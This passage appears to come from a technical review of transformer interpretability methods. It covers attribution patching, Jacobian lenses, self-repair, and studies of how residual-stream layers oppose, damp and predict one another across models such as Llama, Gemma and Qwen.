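The largest body of evidence on linear predictions comes from the related problem of estimating how much replacing one component's output changes the model's loss. Activation patching, a resampling ablation, measures this change exactly. It runs the model on one prompt, replaces a component's output with its output on a second prompt, and recomputes the rest of the model. This takes one run per component, so patching every neuron activation for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a model from 2022, would take 2.7 billion runs.

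Attribution patching, or AtP, replaces those runs with one derivative. If n is the component's output on the first prompt, n′ its output on the second and L the loss, the estimate is

(n′ − n)^T ∂L/∂n.

This is a linear prediction of a total effect, because the derivative runs through all the later modules.

Kramár and colleagues looked for important components that AtP misses and found two causes of these misses. One is saturation, especially in attention queries and keys. To correct for it, their "QK fix" computes the new attention weights exactly and uses the derivative only for the steps after them. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

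The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a component's direct effect on the loss is 10 and its indirect effect through one later layer is −9, for a total of 1. If the derivative overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 0.1, a tenth of the true value. GradDrop, the second of the two corrections that AtP* adds to AtP, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time setting the derivative through that layer's output to zero. It then adds up the absolute values of the estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one. In a 21-layer model, the pass that blocks the indirect path gives 10, the pass that blocks the component's own layer gives 0, and the other 19 give 0.1 each. The corrected estimate is 11.9 / 20, or about 0.6.

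"AtP*: An efficient and scalable method for localizing LLM behaviour to components" tests attribution patching (AtP) and a refined version, AtP*, on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. The tasks included recalling a city's country, completing a sentence with the right name, and choosing between "a" and "an". Methods were scored by how many forward passes they needed to find the components with the largest true effects and confirm them by activation patching. AtP beat every other approximation tested, and AtP* usually found more components that AtP had missed. Both were only somewhat less effective on a pair of unrelated text passages, so the good results don't seem to depend on closely matched prompts.

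The evidence for cancellation is less complete. Kramár and colleagues highlight three neurons that AtP had badly underrated and GradDrop recovered. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons that had a direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so if cancellation caused AtP to underrate it, the cancellation must have been between indirect paths.

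These results support using linear estimates to draw up a shortlist, which is what AtP is for. They don't show that the estimated sizes are right, because Kramár and colleagues evaluated rankings and did not measure how closely the estimated sizes matched the true ones. They also did not count false positives, since the confirmation step removes those. AtP* did notably worse on the name task when they inserted activations from the normal prompt into the altered one instead of the reverse, and they had no satisfactory explanation.

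The components were also small: single neurons, and the query, key, value and output vectors of single heads. Kramár and colleagues are less sure about whole layers, because replacing a whole layer is a larger change and may have more of a nonlinear effect. The present method usually treats an entire MLP or attention layer as the predecessor, so their good results may not carry over to it.

Their appendix describes a version for pairs of components that is closer to what we need. It multiplies the change in the earlier component's output by a derivative taken at the later component's input, holding everything between the two fixed. When the later component is an MLP, they suggest using the linear approximation only up to the inputs of the activation functions, then computing the new activations exactly. In the ReLU example, this gives the correct change of 1 for removing P. When the whole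 MLP layer is one node, this correction multiplies the compute needed for these edges by the number of neurons divided by the width of the residual stream. GradDrop is less useful in this version because effects that cancel along different paths already appear as separate edges.

### Layer-wise Integrated Gradients

Averaging the Jacobian along a path guarantees the right total for a change from a baseline, but the contributions of successive modules may still not combine correctly. *LIG* (Suzuki, Hino and Murata, 2026) tested this inside single layers of BERT-base, an older model with 12 layers and 12 attention heads per layer. Its method, Layer-wise Integrated Gradients, measures how much each token's vector at the start of a layer contributes to one token's vector at the end.

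Integrated gradients normally explains a single number, while a module outputs a vector. Suzuki and colleagues therefore track how far the output has moved from its value at the baseline. If u(a) is the output at point a on the path, with a = 0 at the baseline and a = 1 at the actual input, the number is

g(a) = ‖u(a) − u(0)‖,

where ‖·‖ is ordinary Euclidean length, also called the L2 norm. The input tokens' contributions add up to g(1), and dividing by g(1) makes them sum to 1.

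This score is closely related to the share. The gradient of a distance is a unit vector pointing away from the baseline output, so each step on the path counts only movement in that direction. If the output moves in a straight line, the normalised contribution of token i is

(J̄ Δz_i · Δu) / ‖Δu‖²,

where Δz_i is the change in that token's input vector, Δu the change in the output and J̄ the Jacobian averaged along the path. That is the dot-product share, applied to changes from a baseline. If the path of the output bends, the two can differ.

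Suzuki and colleagues then calculated each token's contribution in two ways. The module-by-module calculation multiplies the token's contribution to each attention head by that head's contribution to the layer's output, and sums the products over the heads. The whole-layer calculation applies integrated gradients to the layer as a whole. They measured the L2 distance between the two lists of contributions on 1,700 sentences of news text, using 32 steps per path in most cases. For scale, two lists are 1.41 apart if all the contribution is assigned to one token in the first and to a different token in the second.

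| Baseline for the whole-layer calculation | Smallest average distance |
|---|---|
| Every token's vector replaced by the output token's own vector | 0.214 |
| All vectors set to zero | 0.769 |
| As in the first row, with the output token's own contribution estimated separately | 0.784 |

Suzuki and colleagues warn against comparing the rows, because each baseline changes the reference and the scale of the distances. Within each row, switching between their two main baselines for the MLP step changed the distance by at most about 0.001, while the baseline for the attention step determined which combinations ranked highest.

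The figure of 0.214 overstates how well the two calculations agree. With that baseline, the output token's own vector doesn't change along the path, so its contribution is zero in both calculations and they agree on it automatically. The other two rows include this contribution, much of which probably passes through the unchanged stream. The module-by-module calculation omits that route because it holds the unchanged stream fixed in its second step. Multiplying scalar contributions through the heads also loses information about direction, as happens with shares and checkpoints.

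The experiment shows that module-by-module attributions can differ considerably from whole-layer ones. It compares attributions only with each other and removes nothing from the model, so it can't show which is closer to the effect of an intervention. Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge that a straight path may pass through inputs unlike those the model normally receives.

### The Jacobian lens

Linear approximations become harder to justify as they cover more layers. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, use one that can cover almost a whole model. Their "Jacobian lens" replaces everything after layer ℓ with the matrix

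J_ℓ = the average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t,

where h_ℓ,t is the residual stream after layer ℓ at position t and h_final,t′ is the final stream at the same or a later position t′. The average covers positions and 1,000 prompts of ordinary text. Multiplying a state by J_ℓ and applying the final normalisation and the unembedding gives a ranked list of tokens. Unlike the J_k of a single successor, this matrix includes the unchanged stream and all paths through later modules.

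Gurnee and colleagues compare the Jacobian lens with the "logit lens", which applies the final normalisation and unembedding to an intermediate state without any correction, equivalent to setting J_ℓ to the identity. They report that the two agree closely in the last few layers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that in earlier layers the Jacobian lens finds meaningful words where the logit lens doesn't. These words often name something the model is using but not about to output, such as "nine" while it computes 3² − 2 without writing out the steps. In roughly the first third of the model, even the Jacobian lens gives noisy results.

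Each token has a direction in the stream at each layer, given by its row of the unembedding matrix times J_ℓ. When asked to think of a sport and name it, the model chose soccer. Intervening to swap the "Soccer" and "Rugby" components of the stream made it answer "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps brought the new word into the model's top five outputs in 88% of trials.

In a further test, Gurnee and colleagues split a vector representing a concept into a combination of a few lens directions and a remainder. The first part held only 6–7% of the variance, but swaps along it succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swaps of the same size along the remainder. This is good evidence that an averaged derivative can find directions that matter under large interventions, but it doesn't test whether J_ℓ predicts the size of the resulting change. They call the lens an imperfect tool, partly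 because it covers only concepts that correspond to a single token.

An informal attempt to reproduce the Jacobian lens's advantage over the logit lens failed on GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium. The experimenter recorded how highly each lens ranked the model's most likely next token on 60 new prompts. The Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. At the remaining layer, it was better by one rank, 220 to 221. It was also worse at predicting the next five tokens, a task that should have suited it better. The implementation passed a check against numerical derivatives, so a simple error in computing the derivative is unlikely.

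The failure is still only limited evidence. The experiment computed the matrices from 30 sequences, then from 150 in a repeat on the small model, instead of 1,000. Even the larger model has only 355 million parameters, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. Ranking the next token also doesn't test the main claim, that a lens finds intermediate steps, and the experiment included no interventions. The result does show that the advantage doesn't hold for every model and every measure.

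*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) gives a reason to separate these measures. Wang and Reid fitted the lens to Qwen3.6-27B, a standard model with 64 layers, and to two "looped" models, which run the same layers repeatedly. Ouro-2.6B runs a stack of 48 layers four times, and Huginn-0125 ran a core of four layers 16 times in their tests. In all three models, the averaged Jacobian weakened with distance, because Jacobians from different prompts largely agree over a few layers but point in different directions over tens of layers and mostly cancel in the average.

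Over 39 layers of the Qwen model, the lens picked the model's final top token only 2% of the time. But on a riddle about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", it still recovered "Italy" across the same layers, a word the prompt doesn't mention. Wang and Reid conclude that a few meaningful directions can survive the averaging even when most of the vector is lost, so agreement with the final token is a poor test of whether the lens is usable.

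In Ouro, "Italy" persisted within a loop but not across the boundary between two loops, even though the transported vector matched its target better in Ouro than in the Qwen model (a cosine of 0.31–0.45 compared with 0.19). Ouro is trained to produce a readable prediction at the end of every loop, and Wang and Reid argue that the next loop converts that prediction back into its own format through nonlinear steps. In Huginn, the linear map worked over about two repetitions of the core.

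Interventions on Ouro and Huginn failed in the same places as the linear maps. Edits to Ouro had to continue through all the remaining loops, because each loop tended to rebuild the original content. Edits to Huginn worked only within about two repetitions of the point where the lens read the result. This is the most direct sign in these experiments that when a linear map breaks down, there can be a real limit on interventions too. But the comparison across Ouro's loop boundary relies on a single riddle, and looped models are unusual.

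The Jacobian for a single successor, taken at the actual input, involves neither averaging over prompts nor approximating over a long distance. A poor result from the lens is therefore weak evidence about p_jk.

### Self-repair

As the earlier toy models showed, modules between j and k can make the total effect of removing j smaller than the direct effect, either by erasing what j writes or by replacing it when it is missing. The two cases differ in whether a linear map can predict them. Suppose j writes 1, module i reads it, and successor k passes on the sum of what j and i write. Module i could behave in two ways:

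- **Erasure.** It writes −0.9 times what it reads, so k normally outputs 0.1.
- **Backup.** It writes max(0, 0.9 − what it reads), which is normally 0, so k outputs 1.

In both cases, removing j has a direct effect of 1 on k but a total effect of only 0.1. This is because removing j also removes the −0.9 in the erasure case, and causes module i to start writing 0.9 in the backup case.

Extending the linear map through module i would give the right total effect for erasure, since it would predict 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. With the backup module, the extended map would still wrongly predict 1, because that module is inactive at the actual input and has a slope of zero. In a test with increasing α, the total change would follow this prediction up to α = 0.1 and then stop growing.

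A chain of accurate linear maps can't reveal a backup that starts working only after another component is damaged. Only an intervention large enough to trigger the backup can reveal it. The gap between the linear prediction and the intervention's result can be large. In the Chinchilla model that McGrath and colleagues studied, compensation in the middle layers was 70%.

Kramár and colleagues use the total effect as the correct answer in their evaluation, but note that it undervalues components whose loss the model can compensate for. GradDrop partly corrects this, because one of its passes leaves out the layer that compensates. Kramár and colleagues defend using the total effect because direct effects on the logits miss every component that works only through later ones, including all those at earlier token positions. The direct effect of j on k doesn't have this weakness, since k can be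 one of those later modules.

### Does an additive stream justify linear methods?

Researchers often justify methods like these by arguing that the residual stream is linear because modules add their outputs to it, and that linear tools are therefore valid. Hewitt objects to this argument in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, asking what the stream is supposed to be linear in.

A late state is the sum of all earlier outputs, each with a weight of 1. If we add a vector v to the stream at some layer, every later module receives a different input and responds nonlinearly, so the later state isn't the old state plus v, or even the old state plus some simple function of v. It is still the sum of all earlier outputs, but some of those outputs have changed. Hewitt adds that one can write the states of any network as weighted sums of earlier outputs. In a network without residual connections,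 the latest output has a weight of 1 and the rest have a weight of 0.

He also rejects the idea that modules read linearly. An MLP layer begins with a matrix multiplication, but a linear first step does not make a function any more linear. He accepts that adding vectors to the stream often works in experiments, perhaps because residual connections make it easier for training to find functions that use additive information. He argues that the architecture alone does not justify such methods, so they need support from experimental results.

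Hewitt is right that the sum x_k = x_0 + (the sum of m_j) does not imply that the linear prediction J_k m_j will match the effect of removing m_j. The single ReLU neuron is a counterexample. His argument also counts against using the logit lens on early layers without evidence that its readings are meaningful.

The best reply is that the measurement uses the sum only to divide one successor's input into parts with known origins, and openly treats the linear map as an approximation to that successor. It doesn't require the stronger claim he denies, that the stream at one layer is a linear function of the stream at another. The comparison with ordinary networks also omits an important difference. Every earlier module in a transformer is a direct predecessor of the later ones, so we have to decide how to divide the credit among them, whereas a module has only one direct predecessor when the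 weights are 0 on everything but the latest output.

The sum also lets us test the approximation. Because m_j is added into x_k, we can subtract it, leave the rest of the input unchanged, and run the successor again. Each test gives, for one pair of modules, the kind of evidence Hewitt asks for.

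## What the measurements show about how layers use one another

Most direct evidence about how trained layers respond to each other concerns neighbouring layers. Patrawala and colleagues recorded what each layer adds to the residual stream at about 100,000 tokens of WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and calculated the cosine similarity between these additions for every pair of layers. This is how they found the opposition between neighbours mentioned earlier.

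### How strongly neighbours oppose each other

On average, neighbouring layers write in partly opposite directions in five of the seven model families tested: Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2. The average cosine between neighbours is typically between −0.15 and −0.3, and the lowest values reach −0.4. The pattern is strongest in the first two thirds of each model's layers. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models don't show it. Layers further apart write, on average, at right angles to each other or in similar directions.

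These cosines are large for such long vectors. The cosine between random vectors of width 4,096 has a standard deviation of 1/64, so −0.1 would be more than six standard deviations from zero. But this comparison makes −0.1 look more unusual than it is, because a layer doesn't write equally in all directions. In the layers of Llama 3.1 8B where the pattern is strongest, 500 to 800 directions hold 80% of the variance. Patrawala and colleagues therefore also compared neighbouring layers' outputs at different tokens. Those cosines averaged almost zero, with a standard deviation of 0.033, so −0.1 is about three standard deviations from that average.

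The opposition develops during training. OLMo 7B showed no consistent sign of it at 5% of training, but it had appeared in the middle layers by 21%. It comes mainly from the MLP layers, whose outputs oppose those of earlier attention and MLP layers. Attention layers tend to write in similar directions to one another.

Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, reran the released code on Llama 3.1 8B and got an average of −0.123 over the early and middle layers. The strongest pairs reached −0.212, so the published average of about −0.2 seems to describe the strongest pairs better than the typical one. They also calculated a cleaned version that leaves out the first token and the five largest coordinates and subtracts each layer's mean output. The cleaned value was still negative in nine of ten models with gated MLP layers, but only slightly (−0.029 to −0.052) in four of them. In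 one of those four, Phi-3-mini, the sign depends on whether one subtracts the mean.

### Scaling the previous layer's output

The cosine between two layers' outputs could be negative because the later layer is responding to the earlier one, or because both are responding to something else in the stream. To distinguish these cases, Patrawala and colleagues added α times the previous layer's output to the next layer's input, with α between −1 and 1, and measured the cosine again. The next layer's input contains none of the previous layer's output at α = −1 and twice the usual amount at α = 1.

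The next layer opposed the previous one more strongly as α rose, almost linearly, until α exceeded 2 and the opposition began to weaken. At α = −1, the cosine became positive, most clearly in the early layers, so the next layer partly wrote what was missing. This resembles self-repair, although the unnatural input may also contribute.

With no other layer in between, the direct effect that this experiment measures is also the total effect on the next layer.

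Across 46 Jacobians of whole layers, the predicted response had a relative error of about 5% for changes of up to roughly a tenth of the previous layer's output. That is accurate enough for studying small changes, but removing the output completely is a change ten times as large. If the relative error kept growing in proportion to the size of the change, it would reach about 50%. The largest changes tested were half the output, so this check didn't measure the error for complete removal.

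### What the symmetrised Jacobian measures

To find out whether the next layer opposes everything in the previous output or only parts of it, Patrawala and colleagues examined the Jacobian's eigenvectors. Their score for a predecessor's output m_j is the dot product of the predicted response with m_j itself. If J is the next layer's Jacobian, without the unchanged stream, this equals

m_j^T J m_j = m_j^T S m_j, where S = (J + J^T) / 2.

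S is the symmetrised Jacobian. The two sides are equal because m_j^T J m_j is a single number and so equals its own transpose. Unlike J, S always has real eigenvalues and eigenvectors at right angles to one another. If λ_i is an eigenvalue and q_i is the component of m_j along its eigenvector, then

m_j^T S m_j = the sum of λ_i q_i².

The next layer's response opposes a small addition along a direction with a negative eigenvalue and reinforces one along a direction with a positive eigenvalue. If the eigenvalue is −1, the response cancels the addition, and if it is 0.5, the response makes the addition 50% larger.

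They took 50 pairs of neighbouring layers that opposed each other and, in each pair, examined the 50 eigenvectors along which the previous layer's output had its largest components. The eigenvalues had one peak near −1 and another near 0.5, whereas those from 50 pairs without opposition had a single peak at zero. They concluded that the next layer cancels the output completely along some directions and reinforces it along others, rather than shrinking all of it by the same fraction.

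The share compares the predicted contribution with what the successor wrote, whereas this score, which uses the symmetrised Jacobian, compares it with what the predecessor wrote. The score therefore misses everything the successor writes in new directions. For example, suppose the successor rotates its input by a quarter turn, so that it reads (1, 0) and writes (0, 1). Its symmetrised Jacobian is zero in every entry, yet if (1, 0) came from one predecessor, that predecessor has a share of 1. Similarly, an eigenvalue of −1 shows only that the successor cancels the predecessor's addition along the direction of that addition. The successor may also write something new at right angles to it.

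The score also depends on the dot product, so stretching the stream's coordinates would change the eigenvalues of S, though not those of J.

The 50 eigenvectors together account for just over 15% of the variance in the previous layer's output, so the two peaks don't describe the rest. That is only slightly more concentrated than a random vector of width 4,096, which would have about 10% of its squared length in its 50 largest components.

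### Rejected features or leaking gates

Patrawala and colleagues suggest an explanation they call "propose-and-reject", in which one layer writes several candidate features and the next layer, whose attention has gathered more context, removes the wrong ones. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", a layer might propose "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove the first two. They say they did not test this explanation. Their experiments show that the next layer's response depends on the previous layer's output, but don't identify any proposed or rejected features.

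Dam and Gopalakrishnan found a simpler explanation by adding a control that the original experiments lacked. They removed the previous layer's output from the next MLP's input and split what the next layer writes along that output into three parts:

(m_j · m_k) / ‖m_j‖² = A + C − D.

Here j and k are whole layers. A is how much attention writes along m_j, and C is how much the MLP would write along m_j if m_j were missing from its input. D, the "damping", is how much less the MLP writes along m_j because m_j is present. The two layers oppose each other when D exceeds A + C. In OLMo-1B, D grew from 0.004 to 0.304 during training, while C stayed between 0.120 and 0.175 and A stayed close to zero.

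In all ten gated models, the next layer damped the previous layer's output at a given token less than it damped that same layer's output from another token. If the next layer were selectively correcting particular outputs, it should have damped the actual output more. The output from another token also produced the pattern of eigenvalues that had suggested selective correction. Under some versions of the measurement, the next layer damped the actual output somewhat more than a random direction, by up to 44% when the measurement used the Jacobian of the whole layer. But the output from another token is a better control than a random direction, because it lies among the directions in which the previous layer usually writes.

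The damping comes mostly from neurons whose gates are closed. SiLU and GELU are slightly negative for negative inputs, so a closed gate still lets a little through with its sign reversed. Suppose a neuron reads a strength of 2 along some direction and writes along the same direction. With a gate input of 1, SiLU gives 0.73 and the neuron adds 1.46, while with a gate input of −1, SiLU gives −0.27 and the neuron subtracts 0.54. Between 62% and 83% of gates were closed at a given token, and more than half of the neurons in the middle layers wrote broadly along the direction they read. On average over directions, the combined leakage from these neurons shrinks what the MLP reads.

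This holds only on average. Individual directions vary widely, and the next MLP amplifies between a fifth and a third of them. This variation may be why a small selection of directions shows both strong cancellation and reinforcement.

To test the mechanism, they continued training Qwen2.5-0.5B while gradually removing the negative part of its activation function. The average cosine rose from −0.184 to +0.021. After the same training with the activation function unchanged, it was −0.170. Llama-3.2-1B showed the same result, though in only one training run. The altered Qwen model's loss was 0.165 nats higher, so either the negative part does something useful or the model had not fully adapted to losing it.

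Closed gates can't fully explain the opposition across architectures, because Pythia-160m shows it too and has no gates. In that model, the opposition comes from active neurons that write against what they read. Closed gates also can't explain the erasure that Janiak and colleagues found, because attention heads carry it out.

For gated models, the evidence favours general damping over propose-and-reject, because a control and an intervention both support damping and neither supports propose-and-reject. A layer could still use propose-and-reject to remove a particular wrong feature, but a negative cosine or a negative eigenvalue isn't good evidence that it did.

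For the response along the predecessor's own direction, a linear approximation seems to hold reasonably well even when the change is large. Removing the whole previous output opened or closed the gates of only 9% to 13% of neurons, and these carried 3.4% to 6.0% of the total activation. Measuring damping with small changes attributed it to the same neurons as complete removal did.

### Predicting later states from earlier ones

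Layers that oppose their neighbours may also influence more distant layers. One way to study this is to measure how well an earlier state of the stream predicts a later one. Szablewski and Masiak (2025), in *Activation Transport Operators*, recorded the stream of Gemma 2 2B over 250,000 tokens and used regression to fit matrices that predict the state at one layer from the state k layers earlier at the same token position.

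The predictions were scored on features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to express the stream as a sum of a few active features. Each feature's direction was dotted with the predicted state and with the actual state, to calculate how much of the variance the prediction explained. A high value suggests that the feature was already present in linear form at the earlier layer, and a low value suggests that the layers in between computed it.

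They also measured how close a matrix comes to the best possible linear prediction. This requires the canonical correlations ρ_1, ρ_2 and so on, which are the correlations between the best-matched pairs of directions in the two states, from strongest to weakest. For a matrix limited to r independent directions in a stream of width d, the highest possible explained variance, after whitening the later state, is

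ceiling = (ρ_1² + … + ρ_r²) / d.

The "transport efficiency" is the variance the matrix explains divided by the most that any linear map of that size could explain. It can therefore be 1 even when very little of the variance is predictable.

For predictions of layer 10, many features had an explained variance above 0.95 when the source was one or four layers back, and fewer did at larger distances. Szablewski and Masiak estimated the number of directions involved in linear transport as

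(the sum of ρ_i²)² / (the sum of ρ_i⁴).

This number fell from 2,198 at a distance of one layer to 1,453 at seven layers and 1,291 at ten, out of a possible 2,304. These numbers look high partly because the formula measures how evenly predictability is spread across directions, not how strong it is. If every direction had a ρ² of only 0.01, the formula would still give 2,304.

At deeper layers, the decline reversed. Predictions of layer 21 were worst from ten layers back and then improved as the source moved further away. Szablewski and Masiak highlight this upturn in their summary but don't explain it. It may partly be an effect of the analysis, which drops features whose predictions were much worse than predicting the average. If more features drop out at long distances, the average score of the rest can rise. This would be easy to check by using only the features that survive at every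 distance.

They also replaced the actual states at five random positions in a 256-token text with predicted ones. Even predictions from ten layers back caused only 7.1% of the damage caused by replacing the states with zeros. But zeros are a very weak baseline, and inserting the earlier state unchanged would be a more informative comparison, since much of the later state is the earlier one carried forward.

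Like the fitted matrices of Yom Din and colleagues, these maps have two serious limitations for measuring influence between modules. They work within a single token position, and they can't separate the contributions of the modules that wrote to the state.

Measures of similarity between states are even harder to interpret as influence. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, combine the similarities between all of a model's states into one number, which ranges from 1 if all the states are alike to the number of layers L if they are all unrelated. If every layer wrote an equally large vector at right angles to the rest, the result would be only

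2L / (L + 1),

or 1.94 for a 32-layer model, because each state contains all the earlier outputs. Fifteen of the 16 models they measured scored below this, mostly because their layers' outputs were correlated. They stress that a low score doesn't show that a model leaves layers unused.

### Following small changes through the layers

Jacobians measure influence more directly. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* multiplies the Jacobians of successive layers to follow a small change from any layer to the end of the model. Unlike our J_k, these Jacobians include the part of the stream that each layer passes on unchanged. In Llama 3.1 8B, the effective rank was about 436 for the last layer and 6.7 for all 32 layers. Most small changes at the start of the model therefore either die out or end up in a few directions by the last layer.

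Training produces much of this collapse in effective rank. In OLMo 3 7B, the effective rank over all layers was about 326 before training and 42 after it. The collapse also depends on how layers turn a change in one direction into a change in another. Keeping each Jacobian's eigenvalues but removing the rest of its structure raised the effective rank in Llama from 7.1 to 45.4.

The 64 directions in which each layer writes most strongly overlapped with the 64 to which the next layer is most sensitive about as much as they would by chance, in both trained and untrained models. This is consistent with the opposition between neighbouring layers if the next layer damps nearly everything it reads, because such damping doesn't require a special match between one layer's output and the next layer's most sensitive directions.

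A score along the predecessor's own direction can miss much of its effect on a later layer, because a layer that responds strongly to a change usually writes the response in a different direction. In the study, after the unchanged stream was removed from each Jacobian, the strongest input and output directions of a single layer overlapped by less than about 20% at every depth.

All these Jacobians come from an artificial setting, however. The researchers took the stream at the last token of each text and passed it through an isolated copy of each layer as if it were the only token. The softmax over a single position always gives that position a weight of 1, so the query and key routes have no effect, and the value route carries only information from that token.

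This also affects the MLP, because attention in the actual run spreads its weight over many positions and outputs a different vector. The MLP in the isolated layer therefore receives an input that it never received in context. The Jacobians are exact for the isolated layers but not for the model processing the text. Results from this setting cannot show whether an induction head depends on an earlier head.

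### Residual-norm growth and the layer horizon

According to an older argument, a layer's influence fades with distance because the stream keeps growing. In GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers, the length of the stream increases by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, or almost fivefold in total. Normalisation divides by that length, so a vector written at layer 5 and left untouched would have about a fifth of its original strength when layer 41 reads it. One proposed reason for the growth is that modules receive only the normalised stream, so they can more easily outweigh an old vector with longer ones than delete it exactly. The partial cancellation in newer models shows that deletion is more common than this explanation suggests.

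In a related experiment, each module in GPT-2-XL could read only the outputs of the most recent layers, a limit called a "layer horizon". With a short horizon, the loss rose from its normal 3.14 to almost 9. It fell smoothly as the horizon grew, most steeply between 10 and 25 layers. GPT-2 small showed no clear horizon.

This may not show that most useful inputs come from the last 25 layers or so, because the design has a confounder. A horizon of 25 doesn't restrict the first 25 layers, since there are no outputs further back to remove. The loss would therefore recover with longer horizons even if distant outputs were just as useful as recent ones. One could avoid this by testing horizons of up to 20 only on the layers after the 20th, but that wouldn't test the earlier layers. Removing old outputs also shortens the residual stream vector, which changes the scale of everything that remains.

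### Removing one layer at a time

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, ran interventions that separate direct from total effects. They used Llama 3.1 70B on ten school-level maths problems.

The total effect was measured by skipping one layer, letting the change spread through the rest of the model, and comparing the size of the change in each later layer's output with that output's normal length. Skipping a layer in the first half changed later layers' outputs considerably, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less. Late layers still mattered for the prediction, which suggests that they adjust it largely independently of one another.

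Another version of the experiment skipped a layer only at earlier tokens and measured the effect on later ones. Skipping layers in the second half of the model then had almost no effect, except for a few at the very top. Modules at later tokens thus seem to use little of the second half's output at earlier tokens.

For the direct effect, they removed one layer's output from the input of each later layer without passing the change on. (Their formula subtracts the whole residual state, but their description makes clear they mean the layer's output.) The resulting effects were much sparser, with strong effects between particular pairs of layers that were not always close together.

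Both versions report the largest change at any token in any of the ten problems. This makes rarely used connections easy to notice, but a single unusual token can make a pair look important. The results are therefore better evidence of which connections are possible than of which are typical.

### Comparing the measurements

| Measurement | What it captures | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between layers' outputs (Patrawala and colleagues) | Similarity | Neighbours oppose each other in five of seven families |
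| Scaling the previous output in the next layer's input (Patrawala and colleagues) | Direct effect, along the predecessor's direction | Opposition grows with the size of the output |
| Removing the previous output from the next MLP's input (Dam and Gopalakrishnan) | Direct effect, along the predecessor's direction | Gated MLP layers damp most of what they read |
| Removing a layer's output from one later layer's input (Csordás and colleagues) | Direct effect, in all directions | Strong effects between a few pairs, some far apart |
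| Skipping a layer (Csordás and colleagues) | Total effect | The first half affects later layers much more than the second half |
| Layer horizon in GPT-2-XL | Total effect of many removals at once | Loss recovers with longer horizons, but the design is confounded |
| Product of layer Jacobians (*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*) | Total effect of small changes at one isolated token | Changes end up in a few directions |
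| Fitted matrices (Szablewski and Masiak) | Linear predictability at one position | Declines with distance, then rises again at deeper layers |
| Effective depth (Gahtan and colleagues) | Similarity | Successive states are alike, largely by construction |

The direct measurements also show that layers influence more than their immediate neighbours. Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that an MLP damps the output from two layers back 90% to 95% as strongly as the output from the previous layer. The cosine between layers two apart is still close to zero, because the layer in between has already cancelled some of the older output and later attention writes along what remains. A cosine near zero between distant layers is therefore weak evidence that the earlier layer does not affect the later one.

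Several measurements also change around the middle of the model. In Llama 3.1 70B, layers in much of the first half tend to write against the existing stream. Those in the second half tend to write along it and, except for the last few, add less relative to its length. This roughly matches where neighbouring layers oppose each other most. In Llama 3.1 8B, the unchanged stream makes up more of each layer's Jacobian towards the end of the model.

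In Gemma 2 2B, the fitted matrices predict features less well in later layers, even over short distances. This seems to conflict with the earlier measurements, since prediction should be easier where layers change the stream less. But the results come from different models, and the matrices are scored on selected features, not on the whole vector. A late layer can create a new feature by adding only a short vector, which would lower the score for that feature but hardly change the stream as a whole.
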